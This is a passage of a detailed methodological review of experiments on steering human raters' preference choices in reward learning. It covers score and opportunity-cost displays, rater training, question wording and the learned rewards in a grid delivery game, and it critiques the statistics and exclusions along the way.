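The two fields also define opportunity cost differently. In economics, it is the value of the alternative a person gives up. Driving right in the corridor gives up a leftward route that could have ended with 45, so an economist would put its opportunity cost at 45. The delivery screen shows 0, because the van lost nothing compared with the best route. A rater who has studied economics could misread the label, which is another reason to use plain words.

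If people neglect opportunity costs, raters without any help should judge mostly by score, but in the delivery experiments they already leaned towards opportunity cost. This is probably because the delivery map shows the destination and the roads to it, whereas a shop display doesn't show what else the money could buy. Neglect should then be a bigger problem in tasks where raters can't see the better alternative. For instance, a rater comparing two flawed plans for a trip isn't shown a better one.

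### Numbers that are easy to judge

Even a visible number has little effect if people can't tell whether it is good or bad. Hsee (1996) asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw both dictionaries and others saw only one. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average amounts people were willing to pay:

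| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, but most people don't know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number of entries became useful only when there was another number to compare it with. In a later paper, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one set of dinnerware at a time rated 24 intact pieces above a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24. The order reversed when people saw the sets together. His explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that features that are easy to judge often sway people who see one option alone, even when other features matter more. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies with such reversals and explained them the same way.

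Rating screens already show two options together, which solves part of this problem. An opportunity cost of 1 means little by itself, but raters can see that it is worse than a 0 shown next to it. The dictionary buyers, though, could compare the numbers of entries only because they saw both counts. A plain delivery map shows the coins a van drives over but not the best score it can achieve, so putting two paths side by side helps raters compare their prospects only if the screen also gives that score.

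It is less clear whether raters respond to the *size* of a difference, as the logistic rule assumes. A rater who sees a 0 and a 1 may pick the 0 as confidently as if the other number were 10. If most raters did this, they would make fewer mistakes, but they would also disagree too little for the algorithm to estimate the size of the gap. The practice drives may have given raters some sense of which losses are large, although the researchers did not test this.

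Showing options together can also mislead people. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people often choose between options side by side but then experience only one of them, so they can misjudge how much a difference will matter. This is hardly a concern in the delivery game, where a point has the same value however the rater feels about it. It could matter for chatbots, because raters compare two answers while users normally read one. A number beside each answer could lead raters to choose based on a difference that no user would notice.

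## Whether the displayed numbers change raters' choices

Showing numbers in the display experiment changed what raters chose. Raters who saw each path's score chose according to it far more often than raters who saw only the map, and raters who saw opportunity costs chose according to those more often, although nobody had told either group to use the numbers. The size of the effect is harder to determine because the groups also differed in ways other than what their screens showed.

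### The map and the raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the map and most of the procedure from the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. The map is a 10-by-10 grid of cells, and the van moves up, down, left or right. A van that drives into a house or the edge of the map stays where it is and takes the penalty for the road under it, but gets nothing for a coin in that cell. The best plan from every cell ends at the destination.

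The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk who lived in the United States, had completed at least 100 other studies and had an approval rating of at least 99 per cent. By mistake, they didn't show anyone the consent form. They paid each worker $5, based on the median time in a pilot study and a target of $15 an hour, which implies a session of about 20 minutes. A rater with 50 pairs to label therefore had less than half a minute for each, even before subtracting time for the practice drives and the survey. Raters had enough time to read a displayed number, but very little to find the best route on a map of 100 cells.

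The researchers randomly assigned workers to see scores, opportunity costs or no numbers. Every screen included the question "Which shows better behavior?" This wording arguably encourages people to judge the driving more than the score, and the researchers replaced it in later experiments. All three groups read the same question, so it can't explain a difference between them, but it may have weakened the effect of the score display.

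### Two measures of conformance

Conformance means how well a preference model predicts raters' choices when it has the true rewards. One measure is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that an algorithm lowers when it learns rewards. Here the researchers kept the true price list and adjusted only a constant, k, that multiplies every reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·d))

For the score model, d is A's score minus B's. For the opportunity-cost model, it is B's opportunity cost minus A's. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which plan is best, but it changes how consistent people's choices are under the model. In the corridor, the van that goes left scores 3 more than the van that goes right. The score model gives left a probability of 0.95 if k is 1 and 0.57 if k is 0.1.

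The researchers tried 25 values of k on each group's choices and kept the one with the lowest loss. Without this step, a model could fit badly just because raters were more or less careful than it assumed. They describe the 25 values as running from about −1 to 1, but their formula stops at about 0.10. This discrepancy probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because the choices of the group that saw a number fit the matching model best at every positive k they tried.

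The other measure is the share of choices predicted correctly by a noiseless rule, which always picks the path with the better number. It doesn't assume that mistakes follow a logistic curve. In the corridor, the noiseless score rule picks left and the opportunity-cost one picks right. This accuracy is easier to interpret than a loss, but it treats a gap of 1 between the paths' numbers the same as a gap of 50.

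| Noiseless rule | Accuracy in the control group | Accuracy in the group that saw the number |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Lower opportunity cost | 55.9% | 75.8% |

Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions, gave p < 0.001 for both increases. The loss also improved for both models, with p < 0.01 on a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's choices tend to have higher predicted probabilities than the other's. Based on the test statistics, a random choice from a group shown the numbers fit the target model better than a random control choice roughly 64 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model and on which data the researchers included.

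The control figures are low partly because the researchers picked some pairs to bring out disagreements between the two rules, and a rater can't follow both rules when they disagree. With each display, choices mismatched its rule about half as often as in the control condition. About a quarter of the choices still didn't match the rule, even though raters only had to glance at two numbers to follow it. Some raters evidently kept using their own judgement or weren't paying attention.

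### How many people, and which pairs

The two versions of the paper give different numbers of participants. The 2026 version lists 39 people in the score group, 43 in the opportunity-cost group and 42 in the control group. In the 2025 version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues listed 64, 65 and 50, which are the totals across the two batches of data that both versions describe.

| Group | First batch | Second batch | Total | Share of pairs from the second batch |
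|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 39 people, 1,359 pairs | 25 people, 1,173 pairs | 64 people, 2,532 pairs | 46% |
| Opportunity cost | 43 people, 1,501 pairs | 22 people, 1,030 pairs | 65 people, 2,531 pairs | 41% |
| Control | 42 people, 1,418 pairs | 8 people, 375 pairs | 50 people, 1,793 pairs | 21% |

The participant numbers in the 2026 text therefore cover only the first batch. But when the researchers learned rewards from the data, they cut every group's dataset to 1,793 choices, the control group's total for both batches and the smallest of any group. They probably used both batches to measure conformance as well.

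This matters because the batches contain different kinds of pairs. In the first batch, both paths are three moves long. In the second, one path reaches the destination or a sheep in fewer than three moves, while the other takes all three. The researchers added these pairs because they help the score model learn rewards, but many of them are easy to judge. If the short path ends at a sheep, both rules pick the other path. No rater in the data preferred the sheep, because the researchers had removed everyone who did. If the short path ends at the destination, it usually has a much higher score, and most people would choose it anyway.

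The groups that saw numbers had about twice the control group's share of second-batch pairs, so their accuracy could have been higher even if the screens had no effect. The worst case assumes that the displays had no effect and that every rater agreed with the rule on every second-batch pair. The control group's overall accuracy of 48.6 per cent on the score rule would then mean that its raters agreed with the rule on only 35 per cent of first-batch pairs. With the score group's mix of pairs, the same behaviour would have given an overall accuracy of 65.1 per cent, which is lower than the 75.3 per cent the score group actually reached.

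The mix of pairs can therefore explain at most 16.5 of the 26.7 points gained. For opportunity cost, the same calculation gives 66.9 per cent, so the mix explains at most 11 of the 19.9 points. This leaves effects of at least about 10 and 9 points, provided that the pairs within each batch were about equally hard for every group. The true effects are probably larger, since raters probably didn't agree with the rule on every second-batch pair. In the later training experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by giving every group the same pairs.

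### Choices are not people

Both statistical tests treat every choice as independent. But a rater who decides to go by the score will probably do so pair after pair, so 35 choices from one rater carry less information than one choice each from 35 people. The true p-values must be larger than the reported ones.

The p-values are probably still small. Even if, pessimistically, each person's 35 or so choices were worth only about three independent ones, the smaller of the two gains, for opportunity cost, would be more than three standard errors from zero, which is hard to attribute to chance. The results would become doubtful only if the mix of pairs also had its largest possible effect. Comparing one average per rater would have settled the question.

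Exclusions are harder to assess. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a study, but the researchers then removed anyone who failed the survey or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. They later lost the records of those people in a data-management error, so nobody knows how many were removed or from which groups. The number could be large, because Knox and colleagues used much the same procedure in 2022 and dropped 93 of 143 recruits.

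The displayed numbers could have influenced which raters were removed. A careless rater in the control group may not notice a sheep at the end of a path. In the other groups, the same path comes with a score of about −50 or an opportunity cost of nearly 100, which is hard to miss. More careless raters may therefore have remained in the groups with numbers than in the control group. That could inflate the result if those raters just followed the numbers, or shrink it if they clicked at random on the less obvious pairs.

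The second batch is also uneven, with 25 and 22 people in the groups that saw numbers and only 8 in the control group. Equal random assignment would rarely produce such a split. Without the records, it is impossible to tell whether exclusions caused it or the researchers recruited fewer control raters.

### Did the numbers only teach the price list?

Even if the displays changed people's choices, they may not have changed the rule people followed. Seeing "gas −3, coins +3" beside one path after another gives raters a lot of practice with the values of gas and coins. Raters who know these values better should make fewer mistakes, so their choices should fit any sensible preference model more closely.

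Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that there may be some effect of this kind but expect it to be small. They note that they kept only raters whose survey answers showed a good understanding of the game. But raters took that survey after the comparisons, so their answers don't establish how well they knew the prices beforehand. The researchers also found that among the groups, the score group's choices had the lowest loss under the score model, and the opportunity-cost group's choices had the lowest loss under the opportunity-cost model. If one group had simply learned the rewards better than the others, its choices should have had the lowest loss under both models.

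This comparison is good evidence against the idea that one screen taught prices better overall, but weaker evidence against the possibility that each screen supplied the knowledge needed for its own rule. The score screen showed the total and the opportunity-cost screen showed the value of the best route, so each could have reduced a different kind of mistake.

Further evidence suggests that raters in the score group changed what they were judging. The researchers plotted choices against the gap in score and the gap in how far each path had improved or worsened the van's prospects. In the control and opportunity-cost groups, prospects influenced choices even when the gap in score stayed the same. This influence was much weaker in the score group. The researchers judged this by eye and did not run a statistical test, but the pattern is hard to explain as raters learning what each item was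 worth, because knowing that a coin is worth 1 gives them no reason to stop caring where the van ends up.

The opportunity-cost result is more ambiguous. Control raters already considered the van's prospects, but they had to estimate them from the map in a few seconds. Showing the exact figure would bring raters' choices closer to the opportunity-cost rule even if they were still trying to judge the same thing. The experiment therefore can't show whether the figure changed the rule raters used or only helped them apply it more accurately. The difference may not matter much to a designer who only wants choices that fit the model.

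Raters may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Workers who need a high approval rating to get more work have a reason to please whoever is paying, and a number beside each path is a strong hint that they should use it. The researchers could have tested this by showing a fourth group an irrelevant number, such as how many times the van turned left. If raters had followed that number too, much of the effect would come from their readiness to use anything on the screen.

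### A score that volunteers overrode

Raters in a robotics study saw a score and often went against it. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that starts with a rough reward function and learns a correction to it from people's comparisons. To test the method with real people, the researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. Five volunteers made the comparisons after reading a description of the task and completing a short practice round.

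The volunteers saw two animations side by side and pressed an arrow key to choose one. Above each animation was the total reward for that segment, equivalent to the score in the delivery game. Cao and colleagues intended the total as a tiebreaker for pairs that were hard to tell apart, and they asked the volunteers to avoid ties. They give one example comparison and state that most of the volunteers preferred the segment with the lower total in comparisons of this kind. They explain that a movement can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect to a person watching.

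This is weak evidence about displays, because the researchers were testing a training method and mentioned the volunteers' choices only in passing. They do not report how often volunteers went against the number, and no volunteers worked without it. The number may well have had some influence even if most volunteers went against it. For example, the share choosing the lower-scoring segment could have been 90 per cent without the number and 60 per cent with it. Hiding the totals on a random half of the pairs would have let the researchers measure this influence with little extra work.

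The two findings are therefore compatible, but there are also good reasons to expect a displayed score to matter less for the robot arm, the most important probably being that the score leaves out qualities a rater might care about. Delivery raters learned that the aim was to make money, and the price list covered everything that affected earnings. The window-opening reward combines how close the window is to its open position with how close the gripper is to the handle. It contains no term for smooth or direct movement, so a volunteer who disliked a clumsy movement had no reason to defer to the score.

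The robot's total was also harder to understand than the delivery game's score. Delivery raters had watched their score change as they drove, and the screen broke it down into gas and coins. The robot's total summed 50 steps of a formula designed for training machines, and a volunteer could hardly check it against the animation. But the animations gave people plenty to judge by eye. A robot arm can look clumsy in a way that a path on a grid can't, so a delivery rater who ignored the numbers had less to go on.

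The instructions probably mattered as well. Cao and colleagues presented their number as something to consult when in doubt, while the delivery screen had no advice on when to use the numbers. The raters also differed, since those in the delivery study were paid workers with approval ratings to protect. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference had the most effect.

If the main difference is how completely the number captures what raters care about, displays will influence raters most when the designer already knows the true rewards and has no need to learn them from raters. The delivery screen's numbers were calculated from the true rewards, which is why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. In practice, a designer could only display numbers based on a rough guess at the rewards. Raters might override such numbers, as the robot volunteers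 did, and their choices would then help to correct the guess. If they followed the numbers, the algorithm would mostly relearn the designer's guess.

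## Teaching the rule or rewording the question

To show raters an opportunity cost, a designer must compute the best achievable score from every cell, which requires the full price list. Anyone who has both already knows the best route and could program the van to drive it, so there is nothing left to learn from raters. Showing a score requires only the price list, but that list is what the algorithm is supposed to learn from raters' choices.

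Raters don't have this problem, because each has a reward function to apply even if nobody else can see it. A designer who can't give a rater the numbers can still tell her what to consider. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the training experiment, they taught raters a rule on practice maps, where the designer knows the rewards, and then collected choices on a screen without numbers. In the question experiments, they taught no rule and changed only the question on the rating screen.

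### Eighteen practice pairs

Raters in the training experiment first learned the price list and drove the van around practice maps. The score group saw their "score so far" as they drove, then calculated it for three sample paths and got feedback on their answers. The opportunity-cost group learned the "score so far", then the "biggest possible score increase", then the "biggest possible final score". They calculated each of the last two for three paths.

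Both groups then compared the same 18 practice pairs in three rounds of six. Raters had no guidance in the first round. The researchers then told them to choose by the quantity they had learned and took them through a detailed example. In the second round, raters found out after each choice whether it was correct and read why one path was better, even when they had chosen correctly. Before the last round, which also had feedback, the score group read a warning not to favour a path because the van might earn more later, and the opportunity-cost group read a warning not to pick a path that "merely has the higher score so far".

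The researchers chose some practice pairs on which the two rules agreed and some on which they disagreed, so raters in different groups could get opposite feedback on the same pair. If the corridor pair had been included, the score group would have learned that the correct choice was the van going left, and the opportunity-cost group that it was the van going right.

Each rater then compared 50 pairs without feedback on the main map, which the researchers had kept out of the lessons. Each group had 10 raters and, unlike in the display experiment, every group labelled the same 500 pairs. The researchers chose 500 by dividing the display data into smaller and smaller sets to find the smallest size at which the steered choices were always at least 100 times more likely than the control choices under the target model. This is a sensible way to plan for an effect as strong as the display's, but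 it leaves little margin for detecting a weaker one.

| Noiseless rule | Accuracy in the control group | Accuracy in the trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Lower opportunity cost | 68.8% | 75.4% |

The loss improved as well, with p < 0.01 for both rules. Trained raters also answered "can't tell" less often. The control group gave that answer on 27 of the 500 pairs, compared with 3 in the score group and 9 in the opportunity-cost group. The researchers dropped those answers. If they were mostly on hard pairs, the results slightly overstate the control group's accuracy and slightly understate the gains from training.

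### A new rule, or better arithmetic?

As with the displays, raters might only have learned the prices better. The data mostly rules this out for the score group, whose choices fit the opportunity-cost model worse than the control group's did, evidently because they had learned to ignore the van's prospects.

The opportunity-cost group is harder to interpret because its choices fit both models better than the control group's did. These raters had practised adding up scores as the first step of their rule, so some of the 6.6-point gain may come from better arithmetic.

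There is also a problem with the comparison itself. Trained raters and control raters saw different questions on the final 50 pairs:

| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| Score | "which path has the highest score so far?" |
| Opportunity cost | "which path has the highest biggest possible final score" |
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |

The results therefore show the combined effect of the lessons and the question. Which path has the highest score is a factual question, and raters could have improved just because they were asked it. The control raters had read how the score worked and watched their "score so far" change while they drove, so they could probably have answered the score question without any training. Two more groups would have separated the effects: trained raters asked "Which path do you prefer?" and untrained raters asked about scores.

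About a quarter of the score group's answers were still wrong by the score rule, which is odd because these raters had spent much of the session learning to add up scores. Ties may be part of the reason. Two paths of three random moves from the same cell will often earn the same total, and a rater who picks either one may count as wrong.

It is unclear whether the practice pairs could be used to screen raters. In the opportunity-cost group, raters who followed the rule more often in the last practice round did not follow it more often on the main map (rank correlation −0.14, p = 0.71). This is weak evidence because there were only 10 raters, with six practice pairs each. In the score group, all raters followed the rule equally often in the last round, so no correlation could be calculated.

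### From a van to a spaceship

The training experiment only partly avoids the circularity. Raters learned the rule with the same prices they later used, and the feedback on their practice answers relied on those prices. In real use, a designer would have to teach the rule in a task with known rewards, then collect choices in a task where only the rater knows what she values.

The transfer experiment is closer to this. Raters took the same lessons in the delivery game, but then learned a second game in which a spaceship flies across a grid to reach Earth. Each move gives −5 through open space or −15 through an asteroid field. A gold nugget adds 3, and space junk subtracts 1. Reaching Earth gives +50, and the bad ending gives −100. The control group learned both games but no rule.

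After the score lessons, choices matched the score rule 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent in the control group. The opportunity-cost lessons had no visible effect. Choices matched the opportunity-cost rule 72.6 per cent of the time after those lessons, compared with 72.9 per cent in the control group.

Score training therefore seems to have worked even better in the new game than in the old one, perhaps because the new game's scores are easier to add up. An asteroid field scores 10 lower than open space, whereas brick scores only 1 lower than white road, so a rater can often spot the higher-scoring path in the new game without calculating.

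The rule only had to transfer between fairly similar tasks. Both are grids with a destination, a disaster, a bonus to collect and an obstacle, and in both the researchers gave raters a numerical value for everything, because otherwise they couldn't have checked the choices against a rule. But someone who judges a household robot has probably never put a number on a scratched table or a minute's delay, so it is unclear how she would apply "score so far" to them.

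### Tired raters, or little left to gain

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the opportunity-cost lessons failed to transfer because they wore raters out. Those raters had to learn a demanding calculation and then a second game before they started on the 50 pairs. A survey at the end gives this some support:

| Question (scale of 1 to 7) | Score group | Opportunity-cost group |
|---|---|---|
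| How hard was it to focus? (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| How good are you at determining the quantity? (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Both differences are significant at p < 0.05. In the original training experiment, where the training worked for both rules, neither answer differed significantly between the groups.

I would not call a 2.4 exhaustion, however, since it is well towards the easy end of the scale.

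The survey comparison is also with the score group. A comparison with control raters, who learned both games but no rule, would be more useful. Fatigue should grow over a session, so the researchers could test this idea with their existing data by comparing each rater's accuracy on the first and last ten pairs.

The answers about ability also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the question may be too hard even for an attentive rater. To work out the highest possible final score, a rater has to find the best route across an unfamiliar map with unfamiliar scoring.

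Another possibility is that the raters were already following opportunity cost about as well as they could. Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that untrained raters tend to follow it. In the later training, transfer and first question experiments, the opportunity-cost rule also matched more of the control groups' choices than the score rule did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that this left less room for improvement.

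There was still some room for improvement, since 27 per cent of the control group's choices in the space game didn't match the rule. But even in the display experiment, where raters saw the exact figure, accuracy on opportunity cost was only about 75 per cent, so in practice that room may be small. The two explanations also combine. If people can already judge prospects fairly well by eye, replacing that judgement with an unreliable calculation might not make them more accurate.

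The researchers suggest teaching opportunity cost through quick, intuitive judgement instead. Such a course might consist of many practice pairs with feedback and no arithmetic. They have not tested this.

The phrase "biggest possible final score" requires raters to imagine perfect play, which may not be desirable. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposes that raters' choices also depend on what they believe the agent can do. A human study confirmed that these beliefs affect preferences and that simple interventions can change them. In simulations, it was often better for raters not to assume that the agent would act optimally. A designer could therefore use the training time to tell raters how capable the agent is. The algorithm would then need a preference model that includes their beliefs about its ability.

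### A question chosen by vote

Rewording the question needs no lessons or practice task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the questions themselves, and the first author shortlisted three for each rule. All the authors then chose from each shortlist by ranked-choice vote.

| Target | Winner | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?"; "Which path looks better, considering only exactly what happened during the path?" |
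| Opportunity cost | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | "Which path shows better decision-making?"; "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" |

The vote measured what four researchers expected to work. A small pilot with raters would have been a better guide, particularly as two of the three opportunity-cost options differ by a single verb. One of the losing score options also looks more exact than the winner. If the task ended after the path, raters would have no future for the van to consider, so comparing scores would be the only sensible way to choose. "Immediate outcomes" is less exact, because a rater could count ending up next to the destination as one.

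In the first question experiment, nine raters per group labelled pairs from the delivery game. The control group was again asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking about immediate outcomes raised accuracy under the score rule from 54.8 to 65.2 per cent, and the loss improved significantly (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making did not raise accuracy under the opportunity-cost rule, which went from 69.9 to 68.7 per cent, and the loss barely changed (p = 0.69).

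The score question moved raters only partway toward the *score* model. Plots of the choices show that the van's prospects still influenced raters in all three groups, whereas score training had largely removed that influence. The decision-making question also brought choices slightly closer to the *score* model than the control question did, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Perhaps raters took good decision-making to mean avoiding visible penalties such as roadblocks, although a good driver sometimes accepts them.

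### Asking about luck

The second question experiment added the random tunnels, so that judging by opportunity cost and judging by change in expected return no longer led to the same answers. Entering a tunnel uses no gas and is a good gamble only when the van is far from the destination. On the raters' map, the two leftmost tunnels were worth entering and the two rightmost were not.

Each group of ten raters saw one of three questions. These were the control question, the decision-making question, and a new one aimed at expected return: "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped the new wording would make raters think about both the reward within the path and where the path left the van.

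It raised accuracy under the expected-return rule only from 67.8 to 69.4 per cent, and the loss did not change significantly (p = 0.88). The decision-making question did no better than before. Accuracy under the opportunity-cost rule fell from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent, although the loss improved slightly (p = 0.41).

The only significant result was unintended. Choices made under the "start with" question fit the *opportunity-cost* model better than the control group's choices did. The wording may explain this, because a person who imagines starting with a path may picture choosing it before she knows where the tunnel leads. She would then be judging the gamble rather than its result.

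But the evidence for this shift is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a Wilcoxon test, which normally excludes any pair on which the two groups' choices have the same likelihood. The reported statistics imply that about 120 pairs counted when they tested these choices under the expected-return model, but well over 200 when they tested the same choices under the opportunity-cost model. The most likely reason is that they fitted a different scaling constant k to each group in the second test, which makes likelihoods differ even where both raters picked the same path. A larger k can mean that a group follows the model more consistently, but the test may have counted that one fact about the group hundreds of times.

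### Who stayed in the data

The researchers again removed raters who failed the survey or the sheep test. This time they counted how many they removed and replaced each one with a new recruit who labelled the same pairs.

| Experiment | Control | Score | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 of 19 removed | 9 of 19 removed | 1 of 11 removed |
| First question experiment | 11 of 20 removed | 9 of 18 removed | 13 of 22 removed |

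The imbalance in the training experiment could be due to chance, but the lessons may have caused it. Two of the six survey questions depend on understanding that a step that lowers the score can lead to a better outcome later. The opportunity-cost lessons teach this, while the score lessons teach raters to ignore what comes later.

The trained opportunity-cost group therefore includes nearly everyone who started, while the control group includes only the better-performing half. The gain of 6.6 points is probably an underestimate, since the missing control raters would presumably have matched the rule less often. The equal numbers for the score and control groups don't fully rule out bias in that comparison either, because different kinds of people may have failed in each.

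In the first question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people. They planned for ten raters per group but stopped at nine, because they hadn't found a tenth in the decision-making group who passed the survey, and the pool of available people might have changed if they had kept looking. They could have avoided much of this problem by giving the survey just before the first real pair. All three groups had identical training up to then, so the survey would have removed the same kinds of people from each.

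### Ticks and p-values

The paper's summary of its results is in places more favourable than its appendix. For the decision-making question in the game without chance, the summary reports a non-significant change in accuracy in the intended direction, but accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

The summary also gives the accuracy gain from score training in the space game as significant at p < 0.01, while the appendix reports p = 0.049. The appendix is probably wrong, because a gap of 26 percentage points between two sets of nearly 500 choices would give a p-value far below 0.001. For opportunity-cost training in the delivery game, the appendix's p-value of 0.0025 seems too low, since the reported percentages and dataset sizes imply a value between 0.02 and 0.03. Some of these discrepancies may arise because the summary refers to a paired test and the appendix to Fisher's exact test.

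The number of raters matters more than any of this, because one rater's 50 choices are not independent. If raters' individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two groups of ten would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The effect of score training would then be about five standard errors from zero in the delivery game and six in the space game. The effect of the score question would be just over two standard errors from zero, and that of opportunity-cost training only one and a half. The decision-making question could also have a real benefit of several points that nine raters per group were too few to detect.

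### What each method costs

| Method | What the designer needs | Change in accuracy, score | Change in accuracy, opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Lessons that use the task's own rewards | +21.8 points | +6.6 points |
| Training, new game | Lessons in another task with known rewards | +26.3 points | −0.3 points |
| New question, no chance | A suitable wording | +10.4 points | −1.2 points |
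| New question, with chance | A suitable wording | Not tested | −4.7 points |

Showing the numbers produced gains of 27 and 20 points, partly because of the uneven mix of pairs, but it requires the most knowledge. For score, training had about twice the effect of the new question and cost about twice as much. The researchers recruited participants through the website Prolific and paid $7.50 for a session with training and $3.75 for one without. If they also paid the people they later removed, each usable rater cost $14.25 in the score-training group and $7.50 in the score-question group.

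The lessons took about 15 minutes, which is half of a short experiment but a tiny part of the work for someone who will rate behaviour for weeks. These experiments didn't test whether raters would still follow the rule after weeks, since everyone made their choices straight after the lessons.

Neither teaching raters the opportunity cost rule nor rewording the question has a convincing effect on how well their choices match the rule outside the game in which they learned it. A designer who wants choices that follow this rule might do as well to ask "Which path do you prefer?" and have the algorithm assume opportunity cost, since raters' choices already matched the rule 66 to 73 per cent of the time with that question.

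## Whether the altered choices yield better reward functions

A designer wants raters' choices to fit the assumed model so that the algorithm learns better rewards, but a good fit doesn't guarantee better rewards. In 2022, Knox and colleagues ran simulations on 100 random delivery maps, using each model to learn rewards from choices that followed it exactly. With 3,000 choices per map, the score model led to near-optimal driving on only 91 maps, compared with 96 for the opportunity-cost model. With 30 choices per map, the figures were 73 and 83.

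Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tested the learned rewards separately in each of their experiments.

### From choices to a driving grade

The test has five steps:

1. Cut every group's dataset to the size of the smallest one in that experiment. This left 1,793 choices per group in the display experiment, 473 in the training experiment and 434 in the first question experiment.
2. Shuffle the choices and split them into training sets of equal size, then repeat this with 10 random seeds. Splitting 473 choices into 10 sets of about 47, for example, gives 100 training sets over the 10 seeds.
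3. Learn a reward function from each training set. The function is linear, which means that it has one weight for each feature of the game, such as brick or a coin, and adds up the weights that apply to a step.
4. Compute the best driving policy for the learned rewards. If several moves are equally good, the policy picks among them at random.
5. Work out what this policy would earn under the true price list, averaged over all the cells where the van might start.

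The researchers then put the result on a scale on which random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1:

normalised return = (policy's average − random average) / (best average − random average)

Suppose random driving earns −60 on average and the best policy earns 40. A policy that earns 35 then has a normalised return of 95/100, or 0.95, and one that earns 28 has a normalised return of 0.88. The researchers count anything above 0.9 as near-optimal, and they plot the share of training sets that reach this level.

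The threshold makes the plots easy to read, but it doesn't show how far a return falls short. On the scale above, a normalised return of 0.88 counts as a failure, and so does the −9.4 of a van that drives along white road for ever. Without discounting, that van would lose an infinite number of points, so the researchers apply a discount factor of 0.999, which makes each step count for 0.1 per cent less than the one before and limits the loss to about 1,000 points. They also plotted how often the learned rewards beat random driving, and the groups generally came out in the same order.

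In step 3, the opportunity-cost algorithm uses a library of 70 policies, which Knox and colleagues generated from random reward functions, instead of solving the map again for every set of weights. It estimates the reward each policy would collect under the current weights and mainly uses the highest estimate. Knox and colleagues removed any policy that was optimal under the true rewards, so that the library didn't already contain the answer. The algorithm still needs a model of how every move changes the van's position, which is easy to provide on a grid and much harder in most real tasks.

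### Ten comparisons

Each row below compares a steered group with its control group, using the model towards which the researchers were trying to move the raters.

| Experiment | Target model | Significantly lower loss under the target model? | How often the rewards led to near-optimal driving, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Score | Yes | More often, but equal at the largest training set |
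| Display | Opportunity cost | Yes | More often, in a similar pattern |
| Training | Score | Yes | Less often |
| Training | Opportunity cost | Yes | More often |
| Transfer | Score | Yes | More often |
| Transfer | Opportunity cost | No | More often |
| Question, no chance | Score | Yes | More often |
| Question, no chance | Opportunity cost | No | More often |
| Question, with chance | Change in expected return | No | More often |
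| Question, with chance | Opportunity cost | No | More often with large training sets, equally or less often with small ones |

The rewards improved in eight of the ten comparisons. They improved in five of the six where raters' choices had clearly moved towards the target model, and in three of the four where they hadn't. If better conformance had improved the rewards, the gap between those proportions should be larger. With only ten comparisons, the results don't show whether conformance matters.

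The last column of the table comes from reading curves on a plot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call these assessments qualitative and report no significance tests, whereas Knox and colleagues did test their reward-learning results in 2022. The number of training sets also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a hundred training sets may all come from the same 473 choices by the same ten people. Reshuffling shows how much the result depends on which choices are grouped together, but not how it would change with ten other raters. If a training set contains the whole dataset, all ten seeds produce the same set.

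Relearning the rewards with one rater left out at a time would give some idea of how much the results depend on individuals. A simpler check, also possible with the existing data, is to compare the control groups' curves from the training experiment and the first question experiment. Both groups followed the same procedure and labelled pairs from the same set of 500, so any difference between their curves must come from the raters or from the slightly smaller dataset in the question experiment. If those two curves are as far apart as a steered group's and its control's, the gains in the table are weak evidence that steering improves the learned rewards.

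In the transfer experiment, lessons in opportunity cost did not make raters follow it any better in the space game, yet the rewards learned from their choices were better than the control group's. This seems more likely to be chance than a result of the trained raters making as many mistakes but on less important pairs. A mistake about two paths that differ by 1 point distorts the learned rewards less than a mistake about two that differ by 50, but the loss, which penalises mistakes on wide gaps heavily, was slightly worse for the trained group.

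Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training-based interventions led to better-aligned reward functions, but their summary table marks score training in the delivery game as having the opposite effect. This happened even though the same training had raised accuracy under the score rule by more than 20 points.

### A constant that choices can't reveal

The score model has a weakness that no amount of rater training can fix. Suppose the algorithm adds the same amount, c, to the reward for every step. For two segments of n moves each,

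(score of A + nc) − (score of B + nc) = score of A − score of B

The constant cancels, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer the true rewards to the shifted ones.

The shift can still change the best plan. If c is 2 in the corridor, a plain step gives 1 instead of −1, a coin step gives 2 instead of 0, and reaching the goal gives 52. The van that goes three cells left now scores 6 and the van that goes right scores 3, so the gap is still 3. But driving straight to the goal earns 56 in total, while driving back and forth among the coins earns 2 per move indefinitely and passes 56 on the 29th move. Even a small shift would have the same effect here, because moving between coin cells already gives 0 without the shift. With the researchers' discount factor, a c of about 0.05 is enough to keep the van among the coins.

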